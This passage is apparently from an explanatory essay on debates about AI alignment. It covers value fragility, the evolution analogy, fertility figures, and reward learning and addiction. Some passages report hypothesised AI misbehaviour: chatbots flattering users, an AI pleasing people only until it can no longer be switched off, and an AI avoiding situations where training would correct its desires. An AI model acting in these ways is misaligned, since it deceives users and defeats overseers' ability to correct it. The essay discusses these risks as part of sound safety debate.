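(1/p) × [s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))] bits.

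The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because the AI may not be able to achieve a given safe outcome, so the goal has to identify enough alternatives.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is achievable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. The formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than a typical photograph. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. If just picking out a safe outcome took a terabyte, the same calculation would give about half a million terabytes. The theorem doesn't settle whether a safe goal is practical, because that depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody knows how to measure.

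The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome tells the AI nothing about any other. An AI that learns people dislike being poisoned on Monday would learn nothing about whether they dislike being poisoned on Tuesday. Grace's case depends on machines generalising from examples, which this assumption rules out. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps if all the outcomes in a group are achievable in exactly the same circumstances. But a broad group, such as all the futures in which people carry on with their lives, may be achievable in almost all circumstances. The factor 1/p would then be close to 1, and the minimum would be very small.

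They also proved that even a goal with very little information can do some good if the AI's capabilities are limited by the right amount. The website example suggests the same, because the robot there did good until it went too far.

### Are people as dangerous to each other as AI is?

None of these arguments depends on the optimiser being a machine. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks what they imply about people. The "atheism" in the title is a lack of trust. Yudkowsky doesn't trust an AI to turn out good by itself, but he does trust human values to some extent. Carlsmith asks whether Yudkowsky's own arguments undermine even that limited trust.

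Carlsmith's version of the case for fragility rests on extremal Goodhart's law. If two slightly different sets of values are uncorrelated far from familiar situations, a future that is perfect by one set is no better than a random one by the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to most people. Carlsmith says this isn't conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the two sets stop agreeing. The argument also sets no minimum size for the difference, so it seems to apply to two humans as much as to a human and an AI.

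Some of Yudkowsky's examples describe things that people want. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with wonderful experiences inside a machine. If they still thought so after careful reflection and got to decide the whole future, by Yudkowsky's standards they would destroy nearly everything of value, as a misaligned AI would.

Carlsmith's clearest example is two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They often think alike and read the same blogs, and they agree that treating a sick child is good. But Carlsmith expects that if each decided the whole future, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian would leave it empty.

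Suppose a future contains 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. A classical utilitarian scores it 999 and a negative utilitarian scores it −1. Both score an empty universe 0, so the negative utilitarian prefers the empty one. The gap between their scores equals the amount of happiness, which is small in most everyday decisions but has no limit when someone decides the whole future. The 2e limit therefore doesn't protect them, and at least some human disagreements aren't the harmless kind.

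However, the two are not equally dangerous to each other, even though their values differ by the same amount in both directions. If the classical utilitarian managed to create 1,000 units of happiness with no suffering, the negative utilitarian would score that future 0, the best score those values allow. So the negative utilitarian might lose little or nothing if the classical one were in charge, whereas the classical utilitarian would lose everything if the negative one were.

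Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks moral systems agree about ordinary life because people designed them to match the same everyday judgements. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. Alexander suggests that their systems, taken to extremes, would recommend very different futures: a universe full of rats on heroin, eternal hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and universal libertarianism. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, Alexander (2018) similarly argues that people with different ideas of what happiness is mostly agree about who is happy, but not about extreme cases.

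These examples are jokes with a serious point, but they are about theories, and few people accept every conclusion of a theory they hold. Most utilitarians would start to doubt their theory if they found that it recommended drugged rats. A person's values include reactions like this, which the written theory leaves out, so two people's values may be closer than the theories they defend. That helps only if they keep taking those reactions seriously once they have the power to ignore them.

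Carlsmith follows the reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If any difference in values is fatal, you can't trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself next year, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change your values. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this, but anyone who thinks small differences are fatal has to explain where the reasoning stops.

### Agreeing after enough thought

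The worry about slightly different values might not apply between humans if enough careful thought would lead everyone to the same values. For example, Yudkowsky and the friends who like experience machines might end up agreeing on the importance of contact with reality. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended.

This hypothesis is especially awkward for Yudkowsky. He argues that an AI's beliefs will become accurate because false ones lead to failures, but that nothing similar corrects its values, so reflection could take them almost anywhere. Carlsmith asks why the same isn't true of people, who also have conflicting motives that they try to sort out as they go along. One answer is that people start much closer together, with similar brains and upbringings. But giving this answer means accepting that similar starting points can lead to similar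 conclusions, so it matters how similar to people an AI trained on human examples would be.

Convergence would also need people to act on what they came to believe. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, compares a very good future to an aeroplane. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for flight. Similarly, people who aim for a very good future might reach one even if few possible futures are very good. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers can tell when a plane has crashed, while people who had settled on the wrong values might never notice.

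### Values that stop wanting more

People may also be less dangerous because many of their desires can be fully satisfied. Someone who wants a comfortable home and a healthy family can have both with a tiny part of the universe's resources, and might then use the rest to fulfil other people's wishes. Carlsmith calls this possibility saturation, but doubts we can simply assume it. He adds that if saturation makes people safer, designers might be able to give AI systems values that saturate too.

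Saturation isn't enough by itself. Suppose a ruler gets 99% of what they want from one planet and the other 1% from owning the rest of the universe. If they care about nothing else and lose nothing by taking the rest, they will take it. Even one desire that can never be fully satisfied causes the same problem. A ruler who wants a happy family and as many cathedrals as possible will look after the family and then fill the universe with cathedrals.

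The ruler also needs to care about what others want, though perhaps only a little. If the ruler gives everyone else a thousandth of the universe, people with limited desires could get nearly everything they hoped for. But somebody who wants as much happiness as physically possible would get only a thousandth of what they might have had. Small differences in values therefore do the most harm when the people affected want as much as possible of something. Most people don't seem to be like this in daily life, but they have never had a universe's resources available to them.

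### A weaker claim

The 2e limit is a counterexample to the claim that any small difference in values is fatal. A more defensible claim is that a difference is fatal under strong optimisation if the optimiser's values give no weight to something essential, or badly overrate even one kind of worthless future. Some pairs of people probably differ in these ways and others don't. Carlsmith expects that a great many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. This is a guess, but it is consistent only with the weaker claim.

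A future can also fall short of the best without being worthless. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the future could fall far short of what humanity might have achieved, even without any obvious catastrophe and even if everyone alive today gets most of what they want for themselves. Forethought measures this shortfall with gambles. If you would rather have a 60% chance of a near-ideal future and a 40% chance of extinction than be certain of some pleasant future, then the pleasant future is worth less than 60% of the ideal to you. Someone else's ideal future could achieve only half the possible value by your standards and still be far better than the world has ever been.

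Carlsmith mainly responds by questioning whether anyone should have this much power. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because nobody gets to optimise the whole universe. In his words, our present arrangement involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as dictators. But he doesn't think dividing power is enough, because some of it has to belong to agents who care about good things. If one AI wants staples and another wants thumb-tacks, a fair settlement between them may leave nothing for humans.

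One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if the appearance of powerful agents with different values is bad for you, then ordinary population growth should be too, because every new person has different values and reduces your share of power. Yet hardly anyone thinks they would be better off in a world with a tenth as many people, so the reader concluded that the argument must contain a mistake. The comparison works well against the idea that different values are dangerous in themselves, but less well against the fear of a single dictator, since a baby starts with no power and spends about twenty years learning to live with other people.

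## Natural selection and the desires it gave people

Nobody has ever become a superintelligent dictator, so predictions about what one would do rest mostly on imagination. But humanity as a whole is far more powerful than its distant ancestors, while its basic desires have changed little. Those desires are clearly imperfect by the standard of reproductive success, and we can see how they affected it as people gained power by counting the children they had.

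Pessimists about AI see a warning in this, because a process that shaped minds by one standard produced minds that care about other things. Some critics reply that people succeed even by that standard. Others doubt that natural selection had a single standard, or that we can learn much about AI from its results.

### Why people don't set out to spread their genes

Biologists measure reproductive success as fitness, which in its simplest version is the number of offspring an individual leaves in the next generation. Inclusive genetic fitness also counts the help an individual gives to relatives who share its genes. Suppose insects with one version of a gene leave four surviving offspring each, and those with another version leave three. If the two groups start out equal in size, the first will make up 88% of the population after seven generations, whether or not any insect wants this or knows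 about it.

Selection can therefore favour a desire only through what an animal does because of it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses squirrels as an example. Squirrels that hide nuts are more likely to survive the winter. They have an urge to hide nuts because that is much simpler than a brain that understands seasons and hunger, which they would need to plan for winter. The urge works well enough, even though squirrels in a handful of studies failed to recover 70% or more of their nuts.

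Human tastes arose in a similar way. A gene could more easily link pleasure to the taste of sugar than to the concept of nutrition, and sweet food was usually nutritious at the time. People who wanted sex and status and cared about their relatives also tended to leave more descendants.

Our ancestors couldn't have aimed at spreading their genes, because nobody had the idea. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that the concept of natural selection is less than two centuries old. Inclusive genetic fitness is even harder to grasp, because it depends on shared genetic *variation* rather than the total number of shared genes. Your sister counts as one-half related to you, although even a chimpanzee shares about 95% of your genes.

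### The pessimistic reading

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, human desires are proxies for reproductive success that worked while people had few options. Technology then gave people ways to satisfy those desires without reproducing. Contraception allows sex without children, and sweeteners such as sucralose provide sweetness without calories. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares summarised the point as "You don't get what you train for." He said that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one once they could make Oreos and Doritos.

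*A lot of people want kids*, another part of the supplement, gives evidence that people care little about passing on their genes. Sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas students compete fiercely for places at famous universities. Most tyrants didn't even try to have thousands of children.

Many people love their children, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is different from caring about passing on genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery, preventing every illness and leaving the child's personality unchanged. They expect that nearly all parents would eventually choose it if it were cheap and proven. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares had asked whether readers would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared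 only about fitness would gladly agree.

Soares separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, which he hopes everyone can agree on, is that people don't maximise their fitness. The second, which is more controversial, is that an AI that cared about human goodness only as much as people care about fitness would create a bad future. He and Yudkowsky believe the second claim because they think developers are in much the same position as natural selection. Developers strengthen whatever produces good behaviour, without knowing which desires they are creating. A powerful AI trained to be kind might then invent something that satisfies its own desires but leaves out everything people valued, much as contraception lets people satisfy their desire for sex without having children.

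Sweeteners are a poor example of an evolved desire that works against reproductive success. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* (2025) observes that a taste for sugar makes people ill when food is plentiful, so sucralose brings them closer to reproductive success. Nobody starves from choosing sweetener over food. Oreos are a better example, because people eat them to satisfy the evolved desire for sugar and harm their health by doing so.

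### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that pessimists should look at the result rather than at people's motives. By his estimate, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually stopped animals from reproducing, he would expect to find traces of intelligent species that died out, such as the ruins of elephant cities.

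The absence of ruins from other technological species proves little, because we know of only one species on Earth that has developed advanced technology. Cannell also admits that if our ancestors had become too clever to reproduce, we wouldn't be here to discuss it. But the number of living humans is real evidence against the claim that imperfect goals always end in disaster.

Pessimists answer that selection favours genes that become more common than the alternatives, rather than large populations, and that this can be bad for the species. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 5% more children than non-carriers, but the gene's spread lowers everyone's number of children, by 20% once everybody carries it. The gene will still take over, and the average number of children will end up 16% lower.

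By this standard, a thousandfold increase in the human population need not count as a success, because shares of a population always add up to 100% and one gene can gain only if another loses. People succeed only if they spread their own genes as well as they could, and most knowingly don't.

Cannell replies that this standard gives absurd results. If a gene reduced a species from a million animals to ten, and all ten carried it, the gene would get a perfect score. He adds that selection also works between groups, so genes that ruin their group tend to disappear with it. One critic accepts that this happens but says selection within populations is far stronger.

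Neither measure shows that people *wanted* what selection favoured. The population grew largely because better food and medicine kept more children alive. Parents wanted their children to live, so these advances both fulfilled their wishes and helped pass on their genes, whereas contraception often fulfils only their wishes.

### The old drives still operate

*Indirect lessons from human alignment* (2026), by the blogger dynomight, mentions a dissent from Kaj Sotala, who questions whether fitness was ever the target of natural selection. Suppose a breeder keeps only pale moths. Genes for paleness will then have high fitness, but the breeder is selecting for colour. Birds did something similar in England, where dark moths spread when soot blackened the cities and pale ones returned when the air cleared. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. We should therefore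 expect people to want the particular things that selection favoured, and they do want such things as food, company and children.

Sotala also thinks the usual story about contraception is wrong. A desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because babies need years of care and parents could always withhold it. Researchers found that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to have small families because children are a burden to them, while farmers have large ones because children can work. Modern couples who stop at one child may be weighing children against other desires much as their ancestors did.

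dynomight tried to score how well the old drives have lasted, using seven goals that probably helped people's ancestors reproduce. A score of 10 means that people pursue the goal as strongly as their ancestors did. Status got 10, physical needs such as food 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average was 8.2. dynomight made these numbers up and says so, but it would be hard to argue that people have lost interest in food or status.

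When judging selection's success, dynomight counts only goals that were closely tied to reproduction in the past. Modern people are extremely good at watching short videos, but that isn't a success for selection, because nobody's ancestors left more children by doing it.

The pessimists can accept nearly all of this, because lasting drives are what worry them. People's desires stayed the same, but new technology changed their results. Similarly, an AI might please people only to get something else it wants, and it might stop once they can no longer switch it off. The pessimists add that the moths' colour mattered to selection only because it helped them survive and reproduce, so it is still reasonable to call reproduction the standard.

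Discussing these objections, Sotala accepted that a goal formed in one setting may have very different effects in another, but he rejected the stronger claim that human history shows an AI's behaviour would become almost unrecognisable. The drives that people still share with early humans support his view, since an observer who knew early humans well would recognise most of what people do today.

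### Developers have more control than selection did

Quintin Pope objects that natural selection shaped human minds only indirectly, through genes that set up the brain's learning rules and basic drives. Each person then learned from their own experiences. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope imagines a brain that makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over twenty years. Selection adjusts the genes once in that time. When the person dies, whatever they learned but did not pass on to others is lost.

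A child today grows up with sweets and, later, contraception, unlike a child 50,000 years ago. Pope compares the two children to two AI systems trained separately on different data. Their differences don't tell us how a single trained system would behave in a new environment, which is what pessimists want to know about AI.

Developers also adjust the AI itself and choose what it learns from and what to reward. Natural selection could not favour ancient people who cared about fitness, because they had no such concept, whereas AI models learn about human values from human writing.

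*The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue by Zack Davis between an optimist and a pessimist, adds that selection gave very little feedback. It affected only which genes spread, and many different desires could have led to the same result. By contrast, developers can show an AI billions of examples of what they want. The optimist also points out that people have bred loyal dogs.

The pessimist replies with two breeding failures. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. When researchers selected insects to keep populations small, they got insects that ate larvae. The optimist takes these failures as reasons to think carefully about what you are selecting for, while the pessimist takes them as signs that people easily overlook something.

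Yudkowsky and Soares answer Pope more directly. They argue that billions of examples don't help if they fit two different goals equally well. An AI that aims to help people and one that aims only to get them to say it is helpful may behave identically in training. They think many chatbots have learned something closer to the second goal, because these chatbots flatter users, including some at risk of psychosis.

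Pope's argument means we can't use the gap between human desires and fitness to predict how far an AI's goals will drift. But it doesn't show that developers will get the goals they want. Better control helps with mistakes they notice, but flattery is a mistake that people tend to reward.

### What the birth figures show

A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself without migration, slightly more than two because some children die before adulthood. Women had five children on average in the 1960s, according to a summary of UN data by the Università Cattolica in Italy. More than 55% of countries, home to over two-thirds of the world's people, are now below the replacement rate. The UN expects the global average to fall to 1.8 by 2100.

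The share of the world's people living in countries at or below about 2.1 births per woman rose quickly, from about 45% in 2013 to over 71% in 2023. These figures come from the US Census Bureau, as reported by the Ukrainian news site ForUA in *Демографічний обвал* (2026).

Humanity is probably below replacement fertility as of 2026, according to an abstract by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They estimate at most 2.19 births per woman worldwide, as *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports, and warn that the exact year is uncertain. They put the global replacement level at about 2.20, because more children die young in poor countries. Of the 236 countries they studied, 219 had a downward trend of their own, and in none was that trend levelling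 off.

The population is still growing because many young adults have yet to have children. The United Nations (2024) expected it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of only about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

These figures weaken one defence of Cannell's view, because the world average is no longer safely above replacement. A reader who agreed with him had argued that the average was 2.3 births per woman, above replacement, and that groups with many children would replace those with few. But the decline would take a very long time to undo the success Cannell describes. At 1.8 births per woman, with replacement at 2.1, each generation is about 14% smaller than the last. The population would take around sixty generations,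 or 1,800 years, to shrink by a factor of 10,000.

The other part of the defence depends on whether children copy their parents. Suppose 1% of people belong to a group whose couples have four children each, while other couples have 1.6. If all the group's children stay in it and have families of the same size, the group will make up about half the population after five generations. If half the children in each generation adopt the majority's habits instead, the group will still be under 3% of the population.

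Another reader expected the majority's habits to keep spreading, because no community is immune to outside influence. New research by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick supports this. They found that most of the fall in births has come from poor and middle-income countries, and from women with less money and schooling, who were supposed to be the exception. They suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. This fits Sotala's view that people weigh children against other things, but it also fits the pessimists' view that old desires now lead to different results.

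### What would happen with more technology

The two sides disagree more clearly about the future. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whenever a technology has offered people more of what they like, humanity has taken it, even when that meant having fewer children. They expect the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes to widen until people give up their DNA altogether.

Cannell thinks humans will become the most successful species ever if current trends continue. A reader of Soares's essay similarly argued that if people settle the galaxy, they will have used intelligence to spread their genes much further than any other animal could.

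If Sotala is right, people will use new technology to satisfy the same mixture of desires, including the desire for children. Some already do this by freezing their eggs, going through difficult fertility treatments and choosing between embryos. One of dynomight's readers noted that most people would happily eat a calorie-free sweet but would be horrified by the idea of raising a fake child. Some birds, by contrast, neglect their own eggs to sit on enormous fake ones. If people insist on real children, there is a limit to how far technology can separate the desire for children from having them.

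That limit doesn't rule out the DNA treatment, because the child would still be real. But by 2026 critics had questioned whether the treatment would count as a failure. Selection spreads traits that children inherit, whether DNA or something else carries them. If the new machinery passed on the parents' traits, the family would still be reproducing in the sense that matters for selection.

### Success by which standard?

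dynomight draws two opposite conclusions from the same facts. One is that evolution failed badly, because the best way for a man to spread his genes today is to donate as much sperm as possible. One Dutch donor may have about 1,000 children, so a father of two achieves 0.2% of what is possible. The other conclusion is that evolution did remarkably well, because people invented birth control and still went on having children deliberately.

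The sperm donor makes the failure look larger than it is. A few men could each have 1,000 children, but most men could not, because every child has only one biological father. Still, hardly anyone even tries. The verdict on people depends mainly on the standard:

| Standard | Contraception | Replacing a child's DNA | People so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one's own genes | Usually a loss | A total loss, if only DNA counts | Far below what they could achieve |
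| The ancestral drives | Good for sex, mixed for parenting | Good | Mostly still pursuing them |
| Human welfare | Mostly good | Good | Better off than if they cared only about genes |

Most people care about the last standard, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who say we should celebrate that evolution produced creatures who value love and beauty. But this is not reassuring about AI, because people are in natural selection's position when they build it. An AI might be just as pleased with its own desires, but what matters to people is whether it serves theirs.

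Soares accepts that natural selection has no wishes. He thinks this makes the comparison more worrying, because an AI might decide that human wishes are too incoherent to count, and so ignore them. But people, unlike natural selection, can say what they want, test an AI and retrain it if they don't like the result, at least while they still have the power to do so. Natural selection can correct people only over many generations.

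People have not yet produced a catastrophe, even when judged only by how many copies of their genes they pass on. A couple with two children pass on far fewer copies than they could, but the result is still far from worthless by that standard. The clearest catastrophe, in which people abandon their genes entirely, is still a prediction.

### Whether to drop the comparison

Pope wants people to stop using evolution as evidence about AI, or even as an illustration. He imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because its owners, insane space clowns, fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this, since they weren't going to use landmines. He thinks natural selection's failure also had a peculiar cause that no sensible AI developer would copy.

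The philosopher Will MacAskill took a milder position in his 2025 review of the book. He thought the comparison was a fair way to explain that you don't automatically get what you train for, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Developers can test an AI in many situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and partly inspect its internal workings. They can also train it not to seek power, whereas selection strongly favours creatures that spread.

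A defender of the book replied that evolution was meant to show only that training and the resulting desires can be related in complicated ways. The book argues separately that some problems are hard to find or fix, and that others appear only after an AI has thought for a long time or built new AIs. This reading makes the argument more reasonable, but evolution then supports only the first step, so someone could accept everything the book says about contraception and still think developers will find the problems in time.

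By 2026, critics also had a simpler reason to drop the comparison, because researchers could study AI systems directly. But pessimists worry mainly about what would happen once an AI had the power to escape human control, and nobody can yet inspect such an AI. Human history at least includes an enormous increase in power. dynomight adds that we should judge evolution's success in light of how much people's circumstances changed, and that an AI's circumstances could change far more.

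People who keep using the comparison still have to decide which parts of it matter. The reviewer who defended sucralose complained that you can't tell from an analogy how far to take it. Pope thinks AI training more closely resembles the way the brain's rewards shape what a person comes to want within a single lifetime.

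## The brain's reward system and addictive drugs

If AI training resembles learning within a single lifetime, as Pope thinks, we should compare people's goals with the brain's reward signal rather than with reproductive success. Heroin is close to ideal by that standard, because it triggers the signal without the need to find food or make friends. Yet most people don't want to take it. This could be because of how learning works, because of the particular drives people are born with, or just because heroin is illegal and expensive.

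### How reward shapes desires

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes learning that changes beliefs from learning that changes desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda knows something new but wants the same things as before. Desires change when, for example, someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

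In a simple model of the second kind, the brain has an estimate of how rewarding an activity will be, and corrects it each time the person does the activity:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate).

Suppose smoking a cigarette gives a reward of 10, the learning rate is 0.2 and the estimate starts at 0. The estimate rises to 2 after the first cigarette, 6.7 after the fifth and 8.9 after the tenth. It stays at 0 for someone who never smokes, however rewarding cigarettes would have been.

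A learner might therefore come to exploit the signal, because the formula works the same way whether the reward comes from something useful or from a fault in the system. A learner that stumbles on a fault will want to go back to it. But a learner that hasn't found one might never exploit the signal, because the formula strengthens the desire for things the learner has already tried and doesn't create a desire for reward in general. Similarly, a person who has never tried heroin can believe it would feel wonderful without wanting any.

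Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", meaning avoiding experiences that would change your desires in ways you don't want. It only works against dangers you can foresee. An AI could also use it to protect bad desires, by avoiding the situations in which training would correct them.

### Rats with a lever

The classic evidence that an animal can learn to seek the reward signal itself began with a chance observation, which the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) describes. Olds had put an electrode in a rat's brain and was using a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second pulses of current while the rat wandered around an open enclosure. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last pulse.

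Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that rats repeatedly pressed a lever that sent electrical pulses to their brains, although they got no other reward for it. In Olds's later work, some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

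The rat experiments show that a brain can learn to pursue its own reward signal when somebody provides a direct way to trigger it, but not that an animal would go looking for one. The researchers implanted the electrode, the rats only had to press a lever, and they couldn't have known what a day of pressing would do to them. By contrast, a person has to find and pay for heroin, and usually has some idea of the risks.

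### How many users become dependent

*Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) estimated how many Americans had tried each drug and how many of those had become dependent on it. Between 1990 and 1992, interviewers questioned 8,098 people aged 15 to 54. A person counted as dependent if they had ever had at least three of nine signs, such as failed attempts to stop, for a month or repeatedly over a longer period.

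| Drug | Had ever used it | Users who became dependent | Share of everyone who became dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 75.6% | 31.9% | 24.1% |
| Alcohol | 91.5% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Cannabis | 46.3% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| Cocaine | 16.2% | 16.7% | 2.7% |
| Psychedelics | 10.6% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23.1% | 0.4% |

98.5% of people never tried heroin, and most of those who did try it did not become dependent. People sometimes confuse these two facts, but either could have been true without the other. For example, the first would still be true if every user had become dependent.

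The low rates of dependence among users are less reassuring than they look, because anyone who took a drug once counts as a user. In an earlier US survey that Anthony and colleagues cite, 44% of people who had used heroin more than five times had developed dependence or a related disorder. In a later survey, about half of weekly cocaine users were dependent on it that year. Dependence is also a reason to use cocaine every week, so this doesn't mean that weekly use makes half of people dependent. But frequent users are still a better test of what reward does to a learner, because a drug taken once has had little chance to change anyone's desires.

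The heroin figure is also uncertain because it is based on so few users. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 34%. The survey also left out people living in institutions and people who had died. If 30 out of 100 heroin users became dependent and 10 of those died before the survey, it would find 20 dependent people among the remaining 90, or 22% instead of 30%. Even so, other evidence supports the general picture. Most American soldiers who used heroin or similar drugs in Vietnam did not become dependent there.

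Foresight like Byrnes's is one possible reason so few people try heroin or cocaine, but price, law and availability also matter. Tobacco users became dependent about twice as often as cocaine users, yet nearly five times as many people had tried tobacco. If people chose drugs mainly by the risk of dependence, we would expect more people to have tried cocaine than tobacco. Cocaine has other dangers that might put people off, but cigarettes were also legal, cheap and easy to find.

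Differences between places suggest the same thing. The odds of having been dependent on illegal or misused drugs were nearly twice as high in metropolitan areas as in rural ones. The gap did not appear for alcohol and tobacco, which are on sale everywhere. Anthony and colleagues say that availability may explain this, though they warn against inferring causes from a single round of interviews.

Availability may explain less about what happens after someone tries a drug. Warner, Kessler and colleagues (1995) found that different characteristics predict who uses drugs and which users become dependent. Kandel, Chen and colleagues (1997) compared people who had used alcohol, nicotine, cannabis or cocaine in the previous year and found that nicotine was the most addictive of the four.

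These figures support both sides to some extent. Most smokers did not become dependent even though they could buy cigarettes on any high street, so something besides price and law protected them. But sceptics can fairly say that the very low figures for heroin and cocaine reflect law and price as much as human desires.

### Would people enter an experience machine?

Asking people about an imaginary case can set aside price and law. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. If they wanted only to feel good, they should accept, so their answers suggest that they also want things outside their own heads, such as a real friend.

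Some of this reluctance may be a dislike of change. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave for a real life they knew nothing about. Roughly half chose to stay.

People can also easily refuse a machine they have never tried. Their answers reflect desires shaped by ordinary life, not the desires they would have after a week in the tank. Similarly, if a non-smoker sincerely says that cigarettes don't appeal, we learn little about how they would feel after smoking a few packets.

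### Dopamine as a proxy

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) treats addiction as a case of Goodhart's law. It begins with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid residents for dead rats and later for rat tails. Soon people saw tailless rats running around the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the money.

John and colleagues call this proxy failure. They expect some pressure towards it whenever something rewards or selects according to a proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal. They think such ways are more likely to exist in complicated systems, which offer more routes to a high score, but they say that nobody has rigorously tested this.

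In the brain, the proxy is dopamine, a chemical that helps signal how much something is worth pursuing. Many addictive drugs interfere with this signal, so the brain overvalues the drug and anything connected with it. Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine. The person then needs larger doses and loses interest in other things, including friends and meals.

Proxy failure doesn't require anyone to cheat deliberately, as Hanoi's rat breeders did. In the brain, patterns of activity compete, and those followed by dopamine become stronger. Newborn opossums compete in a similar way, by racing to their mother's teats. One observer counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. Speed is a rough sign of health, but infants with unusually strong forearms can beat healthier rivals. Nonacs, one of the article's commentators, denies that this is a failure, and whether it is one depends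 largely on what we take the goal to be.

The pressure has limits. A company that pays for the wrong kind of work may go bankrupt, which limits how bad its measures can get. John and colleagues list self-control, law and social pressure as limits on addiction. Evolution can also limit addiction, but slowly. The psychiatrist George Ainslie notes in a commentary that some populations have a gene that makes alcohol less attractive.

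Ainslie also asks what makes an addiction different from any other strong desire. Some economists have argued that a person who takes drugs must prefer to take them, in which case nothing has gone wrong. Pernu makes a related point, that addiction is a success as far as the dopamine system is concerned. Ainslie's answer is that an addict's preference is temporary. One possible cause is that people give too much weight to whatever is close in time. A common formula for this is

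present value = value / (1 + k × delay).

Suppose a drink is worth 10, a clear head ten hours later is worth 40, and k is 0.5 per hour. Ten hours before you could have the drink, it is worth 1.7 and the clear head 3.6, so you plan to stay sober. When the drink is in front of you, it is worth 10 and the clear head only 6.7, so you drink, and you will probably regret it in the morning.

This lets us say that reward has led people astray by their own standards, without relying on what evolution "wanted". It also explains why someone might lock the drinks cabinet in the afternoon. People can sometimes foresee a change in their desires and act before it happens, which the rats with the lever could not do.

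Another commentator, Sacco, worries about companies that sell extremely addictive products. This matters for the comparison with AI because a company can search for new sources of reward harder than one person can, by testing many versions of a snack or an app and keeping the one people find hardest to resist. If people resist old temptations better than new ones designed this way, they seem safe partly because nobody had searched very hard for their weak points.

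### People as evidence about alignment

Turner and Pope think researchers should study how people come to care about things. Your genes can't contain a description of your particular family, yet you probably love your family. Somehow, fairly crude rewards and a lot of experience produce minds that care about real people and objects, not just the reward. Whatever the mechanism is, we know it exists because it has already worked in billions of people.

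In one thought experiment, an alien mentions that its people solved the alignment problem a while ago. They built protein computers and trained them with simple reward signals, and some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien can't remember the details but leaves behind a few billion of the computers, which represent humans. Alignment researchers would surely drop everything to study them.

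They contrast this with inventing a mathematical agent and asking how to make it value diamonds. They compare that approach to a friend suggesting an exact latitude and longitude when you say you have lost your phone. The phone might be there, but the friend has no reason to pick that spot. We have a reason to look at people, because some already value diamonds.

The comparison is a little unfair, since a simplified model can reveal a problem that is hard to see in a real brain. Turner and Pope don't reject such models entirely, but they want some evidence that a model is relevant before researchers spend years on it.

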